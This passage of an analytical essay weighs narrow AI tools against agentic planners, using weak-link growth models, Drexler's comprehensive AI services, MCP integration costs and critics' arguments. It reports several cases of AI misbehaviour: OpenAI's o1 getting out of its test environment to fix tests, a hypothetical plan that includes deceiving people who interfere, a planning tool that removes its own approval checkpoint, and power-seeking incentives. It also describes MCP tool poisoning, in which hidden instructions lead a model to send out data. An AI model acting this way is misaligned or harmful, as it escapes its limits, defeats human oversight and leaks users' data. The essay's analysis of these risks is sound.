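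Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment instead of with the human population. If they could do every task, slow-growing human labour would no longer limit output, and the model would give the same result as full automation. If they could only do computer work, the one-third row of the table would apply again. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, expects robots to do the remaining work. He thinks they will match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Part of his evidence is the research group METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. He extends this trend from cognitive to physical work, and most of his argument depends on that extension. He also expects other limits, such as energy, and σ would then determine how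 much they restrict output.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about very rapid growth, concludes that slow automation is unlikely to prevent an explosion. It agrees with Jones and Tonetti that a stronger weak-link effect pushes more of the gain towards the end, when the last tasks are automated, but disagrees about how long the wait will be. The gains would arrive gradually only if AI needed much more computing power and data to do everything than to start speeding up growth.

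A third complaint of Coey's is that relationships measured over past decades may not survive AI. For instance, AI might help scientists search earlier work and choose better experiments, so that research yields more ideas for the same money. Jones and Tonetti's own formula allows a rough test. They calculate a number, Φ (phi), for how strongly growth feeds on itself. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it explodes. Approximately,

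Φ = (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%

where 0.5% is people's yearly improvement and 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year and a σ of 0.3, Φ is 0.98. At 2% it is 1.12. So a change well within the error of a chatbot's estimate decides whether growth eventually explodes. It matters much less for the next few decades, because even in the computer-industry simulation, where Φ is about 2, the explosion takes roughly 40 years.

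Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the AI company Anthropic's institute, assume different paths for AI's abilities up to 2030 instead of extrapolating, and calculate what would follow. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, it does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. These scenarios are illustrations, and their range mostly shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve, so faster progress in AI would not by itself settle the disagreement.

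Coey's last point matters most for narrow tools. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a better computer never makes anyone better at the tasks people still do. But many people use AI to get better at those tasks. If a tool helps an electrician find a fault in half the time, it strengthens a weak link, and the gain can be large even though the electrician still does the task.

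### The value of the last tasks

Unlimited output is an extreme assumption, so here is a milder one. Take ten tasks with equal shares of costs, set σ at 0.5, and let AI multiply the output of each task it covers by ten:

| Tasks covered | Total output | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 8 | 3.57 | 29% |
| 9 | 5.26 | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

Covering nine tasks out of ten captures less than half of the gain, and covering the tenth adds nearly fifty times as much as covering the first. This strongly supports the premise that partial coverage captures much less than a proportional share of the gain, provided that tasks are such poor substitutes for one another and the freed workers stay where they are.

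The calculation gives the same result whether one agent does all ten tasks or ten separate tools do one each, because the formula combines their outputs at no cost. It leaves out the order of steps, hand-offs and errors such as misread dates. We could treat coordination as one of the ten tasks. If AI covers the other nine, coordination grows from 10% of all costs to about 53%, so making it cheaper would be worth a lot of money. Making coordination ten times as plentiful, whether with a planner or a well-made script, would raise output from 5.26 to 10.

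Not all weak links are matters of planning. Jones notes in his essay that computers invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert, and an agent might take over such decisions. But Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. Rewiring is a weak link at least partly because it requires manual work.

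## The reply from comprehensive AI services

If AI makes nine out of ten tasks cheap and the tenth is coordination, whoever can supply more coordination stands to earn a lot. The argument for agents assumes that the supplier will be a planner. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects coordination to become another service that a firm could use, like translation or fraud scoring.

Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, from documents he had been sharing since 2016. He uses "service" to mean a system that delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. The limits apply to the job, not to the system's knowledge. A translation system might improve by learning chemistry, history and psychology, but it would still only translate text.

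Drexler contrasts this with an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent", a single system that pursues goals in the world, can do any task, and rebuilds itself to get better. Such an agent is much stronger than Carlsmith's agentic planner, which needs neither general ability nor self-improvement. Drexler accepts that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he counts stable agents with limited tasks among the services. He is arguing against the claim that a single agent has to run everything, so he could be right about AGI agents even if firms have strong reasons to build agentic planners.

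### Coordination as a service

Drexler starts from the jobs people want AI to do, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or designing a spacecraft. None of these jobs uses every ability AI could have, but customers as a whole need a way to add abilities when new demands come up. If some AI systems can build new services on request, and others can combine existing services behind one interface, the collection can provide anything an AGI agent could. Dana would see one website and get one answer, and her insurer could swap the image model for a better one without rebuilding the rest.

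In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said more briefly that the word "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the word "general". This makes part of the reply true by definition. A collection of services with no way to coordinate them wouldn't be comprehensive, so a comprehensive collection can do anything useful that an agent does. But the integration argument is about the cost of coordination, which a definition doesn't reduce. He leaves room for this objection when he allows that a critic might reject the model as unfeasible.

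He also points out that human organizations already get broad abilities out of narrow ones. A company with a chemical plant needs chemists, engineers, accountants, people who deal with customers, and managers, whose work overlaps only a little with the chemistry. He argues that merging all this into one system would gain little, because the different kinds of work would still be inside it but harder to see. The comparison doesn't settle the question of cost, though. Hand-offs between specialists are expensive for companies too, and they accept the expense partly because no one person can learn all the jobs, whereas an AI system might be able to.

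His example from machine learning has a similar weakness. A translation system from 2017 contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training the experts came to specialise in different features of language without being assigned them, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. So specialisation can help even with a task that looks indivisible. But the experts and the component that chose among them were trained together as one system. Dana's insurer gets its tools from different suppliers, who may never have considered how the tools would fit together.

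Someone or something also has to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests placing every task and service on a kind of map, with similar ones close together. Machine learning systems already represent images, sentences and products in this way, as lists of numbers. Suppose the map has only two dimensions, how much a task involves images and how much it involves money. Pricing the damage in Dana's photographs might sit at (0.9, 0.4), the image model at (0.8, 0.6) and a payment checker at (0.1, 0.99). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two positions, which is 1 when they point the same way. Measured against the pricing task, it is 0.97 for the image model and 0.50 for the payment checker, so the request goes to the image model.

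Real maps have hundreds of dimensions, but searching them is fast. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million positions in milliseconds, and says that the online retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products from among billions. He pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the map. When a request falls in a gap between tiles, a development service builds something to fill it, and the first customer has to wait and pay for the work.

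This solves the problem of finding a tool, but most of the handler's trouble came afterwards. The fraud model was the right tool for Dana's claim, but closeness on a map can't be used to work out that someone should go back and check the date on the invoice. For that, Drexler relies on higher-level services that delegate work to narrower ones, and he describes how they would handle an error like this in much less detail than he describes matching.

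### The price of a new service

Drexler expects new services to become cheap because he thinks AI will automate AI research. He argues that AI will gradually speed up all the tasks people do, including those that make up AI research. He doesn't think this requires a system that rewrites itself, because one set of tools can help build the next, as already happens in AI laboratories. The work he expects AI to automate includes interpreting what the customer asked for, asking for clarification, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it.

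Cheaper development would matter most for small workflows. In an invented example, connecting the insurer's image model to its policy system costs $50,000 and saves the handler two minutes per claim, and her time costs $1 a minute. The connection pays for itself after 25,000 claims, which a big insurer might reach in months and a small one might never reach. If AI cuts the price to $5,000, the connection pays for itself after 2,500 claims. But if the cheaper connection needs $1,000 of repairs a year, an office that handles 400 such claims a year still loses money, because it saves only $800.

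However, much of the $50,000 goes to work other than AI research or programming. Someone has to get permission to use the policy system, find out what its fields mean, and agree with the supplier on who may see customers' data. If writing software accounts for 40% of the cost and becomes free, $30,000 remains and the insurer still needs 15,000 claims to break even. Automating AI research wouldn't obviously remove the non-programming work that holds up integration.

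### Plans with limits

A coordinator that only passed data along would be of little use on a difficult claim, where someone has to work out what to do next. Drexler accepts that AI will do this kind of planning and tries to show that it can do so within limits. In his example, an engineering design system asks the customer what she wants, turns her answers into technical specifications, and then generates, simulates and scores many candidate designs. The job ends when people choose one, and no component has the task of changing the world to suit a goal.

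Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed often matters, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. People will let a machine steer a missile or make a fast financial trade because they are too slow to do it themselves. They have time to think about long-term strategy, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer them excellent options. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority without losing much to competitors.

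Suppose an insurer settles 100,000 claims a year and a person spends two minutes on each, choosing among options that AI has prepared. That takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. Approving each of the eight steps separately, at two minutes each, would take about 16 employees, and doing all eight by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 78. Removing the single approval would therefore save the insurer little, which supports Drexler's view. But two minutes may not be enough to notice a wrong date that has already passed through five tools.

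The options themselves may also be slanted. Drexler warns that if developers compete on how much people like their systems' advice, the advice will become appealing and often harmful, much as news outlets that compete for attention publish false stories. For example, a handler under pressure to close claims might come to like a system that always gave a good reason to close them.

Limits also don't stop a system from being an agentic planner. With a budget, a deadline and a duty to ask before it pays, it could still choose its actions in order to get Dana's claim settled, which is all Carlsmith's definition requires. The limits affect how dangerous the planner would be. Drexler's critics have long objected that the coordinating service would itself be an agent.

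### What language models changed

In 2019 Drexler imagined many specialised systems providing many specialised services. But a single large language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023 he had acknowledged that he hadn't anticipated this, and that it weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build than services. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them. He still claimed that they would add little value. He pointed out that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow job with a suitable prompt or some extra training, so general ability helps people make specialised services.

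This changes what a narrow tool is. The extraction tool and the tool that drafts letters to Dana might be the same model with different instructions. The supplier would then maintain one model instead of two, and work would pass between the tools more easily because both would understand plain English. They would still be narrow tools, but the insurer might wonder why it keeps them separate.

Drexler's answer is the "open agency", in which different systems hold different roles. Several models propose plans, others criticise them, and people use the criticism to choose one. Task-focused agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, and other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles, not abilities, and that the same very capable model could fill every role. He compares the open agency to human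 projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where merging planning, work and auditing into one opaque process would make it hard to hold anyone to account.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car, where a single agent may be efficient and cause no trouble. His everyday example is planning a trip, where the AI proposes itineraries, the traveller picks one, and the AI then only has to make the reservations. Dana's claim could work the same way. One model might propose paying the quote in full and another sending a surveyor to look at the hallway, while a critic flags dates on the invoice that don't fit. The handler picks the surveyor, and the payment tool can't pay out more than she has approved.

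Drexler doesn't estimate the cost of this arrangement. Three proposals and two critiques take five runs of a model where a single agent might need one, and somebody has to read the results. That is probably a waste for a $200 claim, but it could be worthwhile for a factory fire, because the proposals cost almost nothing compared with an error in the settlement. Experiments are needed to find out whether a group of AI systems actually makes fewer errors than one.

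In his essay series *AI Prospects*, Drexler has since turned to the obstacles that slow AI down in practice. *The Bypass Principle* (2025) lists the complexity of human tasks, the inertia of organizations, and the time it takes to discover what AI can do. Drexler expects AI to get around these obstacles. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of the series that was online by January 2026, he writes that AI will do this by breaking large jobs into pieces that suit it, replacing whole processes instead of patching their parts, or bypassing inflexible organizations altogether.

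In insurance, bypassing would mean a new company whose policy, claims and billing systems shared the same data from the start. It would have no old systems to connect, so it would avoid most of the integration cost. It would also need licences, capital and customers, which better software doesn't provide. Established insurers already have these, which may give them time to rebuild their own systems.

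Replacing a process from end to end is very close to what the argument for agents recommends. Drexler now seems to accept that AI will often have to cover whole runs of steps, and to dispute only whether one goal-directed agent should do it. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) goes further, taking the spread of "agentic" systems, in which one model directs several specialised agents, as a sign that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. By the time of the summary, he was describing orchestration as central to AI and systems with many components as dominant. He reads this as confirmation of his model, though someone who expected agents could cite the same systems as support.

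### Forty-five links or ten

This leaves open how much work it takes to connect the tools. If each of ten tools has to exchange data with every other, they need 45 links, one for each pair. In general, *n* tools need n(n − 1)/2 links. If all the tools follow a shared standard, each needs only one link, to the standard, so adding an eleventh tool takes one new link instead of ten.

Few workflows need every tool connected to every other. If each tool passes its result to the next, ten tools need only nine links.

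| Tools | Every pair linked | Linked in a line | Shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 20 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 50 |

For one fixed workflow, then, a standard saves no links. It is still useful if a standard link is cheaper to build than a custom one, or if tools change often. When a supplier changes one tool's output, somebody has to repair nine links in the first arrangement, up to two in the second and one in the third.

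A shared standard saves the most connections when many programs use the same tools. Suppose an insurer has five AI applications, for tasks such as claims, sales and complaints, and each needs access to the same twenty company systems. Without a standard, the insurer would need 5 × 20, or 100, custom connections. With one, each application and each system needs a single connection, for a total of 25. Most firms would probably save fewer connections, because not every application needs every system. The insurer's policy system serves nearly every department, but its image model serves only claims.

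### The Model Context Protocol

The best-known attempt at such a standard for AI is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024. To open a system to AI, a firm connects it to a small program called a server. An application that contains an AI model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, connects to the server and receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool from the list and fills in the inputs. The application sends the request to the server, which carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

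A server for the insurer's policy system might offer a tool called "look up cover", which takes a policy number and a date. Any application that follows the protocol could use it, so the insurer wouldn't have to write a new connection for each one. The protocol doesn't fix the order of the steps, so the orchestrator could still be a planner, a script or the handler typing a question.

Other companies took up the protocol quickly, and Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google announced support in the spring of 2025. When Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, it reported more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building on the protocol. These numbers are large for a standard just over a year old, but they measure developers' interest better than they measure finished work, because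 automated systems download the same kit repeatedly and a public server may have hardly any users.

Software can also write some of the connections. In 2025 Meriem Mastouri and colleagues tested a program that generates MCP servers from the machine-readable descriptions that companies publish of their online services. They used it on 50 services and tried about a thousand of the resulting calls, roughly three quarters of which worked at the first attempt. The failures came from mistakes and gaps in the published descriptions. After people corrected an average of 19 lines per service, nearly all the calls worked. This supports Drexler's case, because 19 lines is very little work. But a call counted as working if the service accepted it and answered properly, which doesn't show that the answer meant what the user thought it meant. Old company systems with no published description would be a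 harder test.

AI models can also write connecting code while they work. In November 2025, Anthropic's engineers gave the example of copying a meeting transcript from an online folder into a customer database. If the model calls the tools one by one, it has to read the definitions of all the available tools and then the transcript, possibly twice. If it writes a short program to move the file, it can skip most of that reading. In the company's example, the text the model had to process fell from 150,000 tokens (fragments of words) to 2,000. But a firm that uses this method has to run code that no person has checked, so it needs a secure place to run it.

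The faults found so far are mostly in security. Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers in 2025 and found general security vulnerabilities in about 7% and tool poisoning, a weakness specific to the protocol, in about 5%. The model reads each tool's description as text, so an attacker can hide an instruction there, such as to send customer files elsewhere, and the model may follow it. Errors by reputable companies can also do harm. Asana, which makes project management software, took its MCP server offline for nearly two weeks in June 2025 after finding a flaw that could have exposed one organization's data to users at another.

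A person copying figures between two windows is slow, but she can't accidentally leak a whole database in a second, and she would probably ignore a note telling her to email the files to a stranger. So part of the money a firm saves on building connections goes to securing them.

MCP weakens the premise that joining narrow tools is expensive, and it removes one reason to want a single system with every ability inside it. But it doesn't favour ordinary software over agents, because an AI orchestrator can use its connections as easily as a script can. If anything, MCP's plain-language tool descriptions suit the orchestrator best, since a script doesn't need them.

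### Costs that a standard leaves in place

In the made-up eight-step claim, each of the four tools added five minutes of reading, copying and correcting, which cut the saving to 20 minutes. If copying takes two of those five minutes and a standard removes it, the saving rises to 28 minutes. A better connection doesn't shorten the remaining 12 minutes of reading and correcting.

Some of the reading happens because the systems don't hold information the handler needs. The handler learned about Dana's hallway only by phoning, so connecting the systems could not have helped. A planner might have thought to ask, and so might a web form with the question "Does the floor continue into another room?", if somebody had foreseen the need for it. Experienced staff also know things that nobody writes down, such as which builders tend to quote too much.

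Systems can also use the same word for different things. The "date of loss" on Dana's claim might be the day the hose burst or the day she noticed the water. If her policy began between those days, whether she gets paid depends on which one is used. An "amount" may or may not include tax. MCP can require a field to contain a date, but it can't ensure that two departments mean the same date. ACORD, a nonprofit founded in 1970, publishes standard forms and data formats for insurers, yet many insurers' IT managers still complain about integration. Language models can now read the notes on two databases and make a sensible guess about which fields correspond, but a wrong guess is hard to spot until someone pays the wrong claim.

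Using several suppliers also makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a mistake. If the misread date had led the insurer to refuse Dana's claim, she would have complained to the insurer, which could have complained to two suppliers, each of whom could have blamed the other. Firms deal with this through contracts, records of what each tool received and returned, and people who check. These all cost money and get more complicated with more suppliers. A single company that sold the whole process could promise to answer for the result, which might be worth more to an insurer than any technical advantage. But the company could keep that promise with ten narrow tools and a script behind its website, so the benefit comes from having one supplier, not one agent.

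### Aguirre's case for tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also defends tools in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger lies in having all three at once. He thinks systems with only one or two of them, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, could provide most of what people hope to get from AI while staying under human control. Unlike Drexler, he thinks companies have a strong incentive to build AGI, largely because a system that replaces workers is worth far more to them than one that assists them. He therefore wants governments to limit the computing power that developers may use and to impose strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties. If joined-up tools turn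 out to cost somewhat more than an agent, Drexler's forecast becomes doubtful, but Aguirre's proposal could still work, because liability would make the agent more expensive.

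## Does the system that coordinates the tools become an agent?

Suppose Dana's insurer follows Drexler and buys narrow tools. Something still has to choose which tool runs next and what to do when one fails. Critics of comprehensive AI services argue that this orchestrator has to plan and is therefore the kind of agent Drexler thought unnecessary.

### A recall notice arrives

Dana's claim is half finished when she forwards a letter from the maker of her washing machine recalling the type of hose that burst. None of the eight steps covers such a letter. If the hose was defective, the insurer might be able to recover Dana's payout from the manufacturer, but it would need the hose as evidence, and Dana is about to throw it away.

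A fixed script has a list of document types, such as invoices, quotes and photographs. The recall letter fits none of them, so a well-made script passes it to a person, while a badly made one might file it as an invoice because it contains a date and a refund amount. Somebody could add a rule for recall notices, but the next unexpected document will probably be of a different type.

The handler reads the letter, phones Dana to tell her to keep the hose, alerts the colleagues who recover money from manufacturers, and carries on with the claim.

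An AI orchestrator might do the same things as the handler, in the same order. To do that, it would have to compare possible actions by their likely effects on the claim, which is agentic planning by Carlsmith's definition. It might also do worse. It could hold up Dana's payment until the manufacturer replied, or follow an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in a forged letter.

The cheapest arrangement depends on how often surprises happen. In this invented example, a script costs $1 per claim, and each surprise costs $20 in handler time. An AI orchestrator costs $2 per claim and mishandles one surprise in five.

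| Claims with a surprise | Script plus handler, per claim | AI orchestrator, before mistakes | The AI is cheaper if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.20 | $2 | (never cheaper) |
| 10% | $3 | $2 | $50 |
| 30% | $7 | $2 | $83 |

So the critics' point is weak for spoiled-food claims, where almost nothing unexpected happens, and much stronger for a factory fire. An insurer could also use a script for the usual steps and call a language model only when something unusual happens. The model would still make a choice, but a very small one, from a short list of responses such as "ask the customer" or "send to a person".

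### Gwern's two arguments

The idea that AI could stay a tool is older than Drexler's report. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to a driver, who can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on it. He thought these were separate steps in the software, so developers could leave out the action.

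The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons why this won't last. The first is economic: a person who has to carry out or approve every action becomes the slowest step. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can never make the decision more than twice as fast. The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the human players, who no longer had to be grandmasters, mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

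Drexler can accept much of this, because his model already lets machines make fast tactical decisions. Removing the human is also unusually easy in chess, since a program can play millions of games and find out who won each one. An insurer has no comparable score for a fair settlement and may not hear about a bad one for months. Speed also matters less in insurance, since a two-minute approval adds little delay, although the claim may wait a day in a queue to get it.

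Gwern's other reason is that agents should be better at the thinking itself, because they can choose what to look at. The image model on Dana's claim could only price the damage in the photographs she sent. A system that could request another photograph might have found out about the hallway. A machine-learning system that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the price above which a surveyor rejects a quote. Locating that price to within a thousandth of the range of possible prices takes roughly a thousand random examples but only about ten well-chosen ones, because each well-chosen example can halve the range that remains.

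He adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. His condition is that the agent must have enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. If the action is paying out money, an insurer could lose a lot while the agent learns this.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar doubt about Drexler's report in *Book Review* (2019). People and animals direct their attention, and people choose which books to read and whom to ask for advice. He wondered whether AI systems that don't do this would eventually fall behind those that do.

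The best reply from defenders of AI services is that a system asking for a photograph is acting within a limited job. Drexler considers this kind of flexible computing useful in any service. Gwern's examples are good evidence that AI should be able to act, but they don't show that it needs a goal that outlasts the job. Large language models also fit Gwern's argument poorly, because they got much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text they had no part in choosing.

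Language models only partly support Drexler's view, though. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents well after being trained only to predict text, so training a system as a tool doesn't guarantee that it will behave like one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The model was still working on the job it had been given, so a limited task doesn't by itself limit the means a system uses.

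### Work that is hard to divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects that making sure each service is safe on its own gets harder as the services become more powerful, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

His evidence for the second half comes from writing the essay. As he wrote, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and reading, and that impression kept changing. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. A claims handler may work in a similar way. Once she has talked to Dana and found her careful and consistent, she reads the odd date on the invoice as a mistake, but the fraud model has no information from that conversation.

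Ngo accepts that AI can have parts, but he objects to parts whose jobs people have to define or understand, because researchers have often got better results by training a whole system at once, from input to final result, and letting it develop its own internal divisions. Drexler's model depends on each service having a known task. Without that condition, Ngo remarks, we could call each lobe of the brain a service. He also argues that many services would need the same underlying abilities, so merging them would be more efficient.

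Rohin Shah shares this doubt in his summary of Drexler's report, though he explains the model sympathetically. He expects services to arrive first, because systems with a designed structure need less computing power, and expects single systems to overtake them at most tasks later. He has since described this as a moving frontier, in which a single system does better at each task once it has enough data and computing power, and harder tasks need more. At any given time, joined systems would do the hardest work, and single models would gradually take over tasks that were once the hardest. If he is right, one model might soon settle Dana's whole claim, while the insurer would still need to join tools together for a harder one like the factory fire.

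Drexler replies that whole-system training has succeeded on narrow jobs, each with one chain from input to output. A broad set of jobs contains many chains that hardly depend on each other. Knowing ancient Greek, for example, does little for traffic planning. He would train each chain well and connect them where needed. Shah agrees that a system with a designed structure copes better with cases unlike its training data, and a recall notice may be such a case. But the parts of one claim depend on each other far more than Greek and traffic planning do, so Drexler's reply applies better to a whole economy than to a single workflow.

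Some jobs also need wide knowledge and have few past examples to learn from. Alexander's example is planning a defence against a nuclear attack, where people would rely on common sense gathered from thousands of other subjects. Drexler accepts that AI would need broad knowledge for this, but says a system with that knowledge can still be a service. Alexander wasn't sure, because if the easiest way to produce such a system is to let it learn by acting in simulated worlds, it might acquire agent-like drives without its developers noticing.

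### A planner made of specialised parts

Carlsmith discusses the case against planners at some length before he argues for them. Many tasks, such as translating or classifying proteins, don't seem to need agentic planning. Specialisation has benefits, most of the AI systems he knew of in 2021 weren't strategically aware planners, and the dangers of planners might put developers off. He also warns that people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. The handler dealt with the recall notice by thinking about what the claim was for, but software might manage it some other way.

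He replies that specialised parts can together form a planner. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings. Another generates plans that the first scores highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into jobs for other systems. The combined system tries to raise earnings because somebody designed it to, although none of the four parts does so alone.

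This looks a lot like Drexler's open agency, except that in Drexler's version a person chooses the plan. Carlsmith agrees that people could do some of the sub-tasks and that this would be a useful check. But he notes that if a person's contribution doesn't really constrain what the system does, it makes little difference whether a person or an AI supplies it. A handler who approves 240 settlements a day, spending two minutes on each, might come close to providing no real constraint. Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that competition will push firms to automate more and more of what people do in such systems, because people slow the systems down.

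Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive helps show that the dispute is about both money and safety. The financial question is whether joined-up tools can earn as much as a single agent. The example suggests they could if the parts work together well enough, which experiments would have to test. If they do, firms would have a strong reason to build agentic planners but no particular reason to build them as one undivided system.

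The same example suggests that building a system from separate tools isn't enough to avoid the dangers of an agent. If the combined system can do everything an agent can do for the company, including pursuing earnings across many different situations, it can presumably pursue them in ways that nobody wanted. Drexler could therefore be right about the economics but wrong about safety. A single model with a small job and few permissions, though, might be fairly safe.

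### Limited plans and open-ended goals

Carlsmith worries that because power helps with almost any objective, a capable enough planner would have a reason to seek it. Drexler's services are supposed to avoid this problem because their jobs are limited.

A time limit might help, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an AI orchestrator could spend an hour getting access to other departments' systems, which would save one minute per claim. If its job ends when Dana is paid, it would lose 59 minutes by getting access. If its job is to keep the cost of claims down indefinitely, it recovers the hour after 60 claims and saves time on every claim after that. The same reasoning applies to getting a bigger budget or avoiding being switched off.

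But this protection works only if power takes a lot of time or effort to gain. If getting the access took two seconds, even an orchestrator with only Dana's claim to settle would benefit from taking it. Shah concedes this, and hopes there will be no way to seize and use a lot of resources within the limit. That seems reasonable for a job that lasts an afternoon, but less so for one that lasts a year.

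Another of the arguments that Shah reports is that a group of services needn't behave like a single agent, even if each of them has perfectly consistent preferences. Suppose three tools vote on what to do with a claim:

- the first prefers paying to inspecting, and inspecting to refusing;
- the second prefers inspecting to refusing, and refusing to paying;
- the third prefers refusing to paying, and paying to inspecting.

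The group prefers paying to inspecting, inspecting to refusing, and refusing to paying, each by two votes to one. Because these preferences form a cycle, the group is not steadily working towards any outcome. An insurer would add a rule or an orchestrator to break the cycle, and the orchestrator would make the whole system more consistent and more like an agent.

Ngo expects the orchestrator to be the dangerous part because its job is hard to limit. Combining tools for unfamiliar jobs takes a broad understanding of the world, and overseeing a complicated plan may take a very long time. He guesses that Drexler would build the orchestrator itself out of limited services. They would then disagree about whether it could compete with an orchestrator built as a single system.

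Shah and the computer scientist Wei Dai tested this idea in the discussion under Shah's summary. Shah imagined a planning service that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a second service that carries out the next step of any plan it receives. Both have short jobs, so he thought the pair would be free of the dangerous incentives. Dai asked what would happen if the plan was for curing cancer. In an hour, a system can write a plan that takes years to carry out, and the plan might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere. A person could read such a plan and reject it, but Dai pointed out that somebody in a hurry might skip that check. Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the arrangement was easier to make safe, because the danger would lie in a written plan, which people or other AI systems could check before it was carried out. If the checks were easy enough, he could imagine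 them becoming standard practice, since a developer would gain little by removing them.

The time limit on the planner therefore matters less than the checkpoint between the plan and the action. *Tools want to become agents* describes how that checkpoint could disappear without any deception. If someone asks an AI tool for the best way to use the available resources, the tool is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective. For example, a claims manager might ask a planning tool how to clear a backlog of 10,000 cases. The tool could honestly and sensibly recommend that it approve everything under $500 itself, which would remove the checkpoint for those cases.

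Saving money on hand-offs can weaken the checks too. Shah explains that Drexler's services communicate through clearly defined channels, so people can see what information each one had. Drexler also allows services to exchange lists of numbers that people can't read, and to be trained together for jobs they often share. Both practices would probably cut errors and cost on Dana's claim, but they would also make it harder to find out why the insurer refused her.

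### Ability that exists only in the group

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from something close to Drexler's picture and find it worrying. They suggest that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general on its own. In their example, four agents produce a financial analysis that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent sends a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then it combines the results.

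They expect firms to build such groups because a top model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. The group might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could find one another and buy the skills they lack. People could also join the group, doing narrow or physical tasks while the AI agents set the objectives.

In this account, if connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. If shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol make connections almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can make it safe. Cheap connections would weaken the business case for a single do-everything agent, but they would also bring the danger of an unsafe network closer.

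Tests of individual agents could miss the change. Suppose a job has ten steps, each done by a tool that is right 99% of the time, and nine hand-offs, each of which works 80% of the time. The whole job succeeds about 12% of the time. If better connections raise the hand-offs to 99%, it succeeds about 83% of the time, though each tool's own score stays the same. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which improving only the routing and communication between agents can abruptly move a group into a coordinated state. Real groups of agents may not change so sharply. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups can do and looking for stable clusters of agents that work together.

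Whether such a group would be an agent depends on how it is organised. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers groups of more capable AI, suggests that a fully automated corporation could have aims and beliefs distinct from those of its members. In a market, by contrast, traders produce prices that contain more information than any of them has, without aiming at those prices. AI agents in a market might likewise become very capable as a group without sharing a goal. Carlsmith's kind of power-seeking would be less of a concern there, but the agents could still collude or fail to coordinate, and it could be very hard to tell which one was responsible for a mistake.

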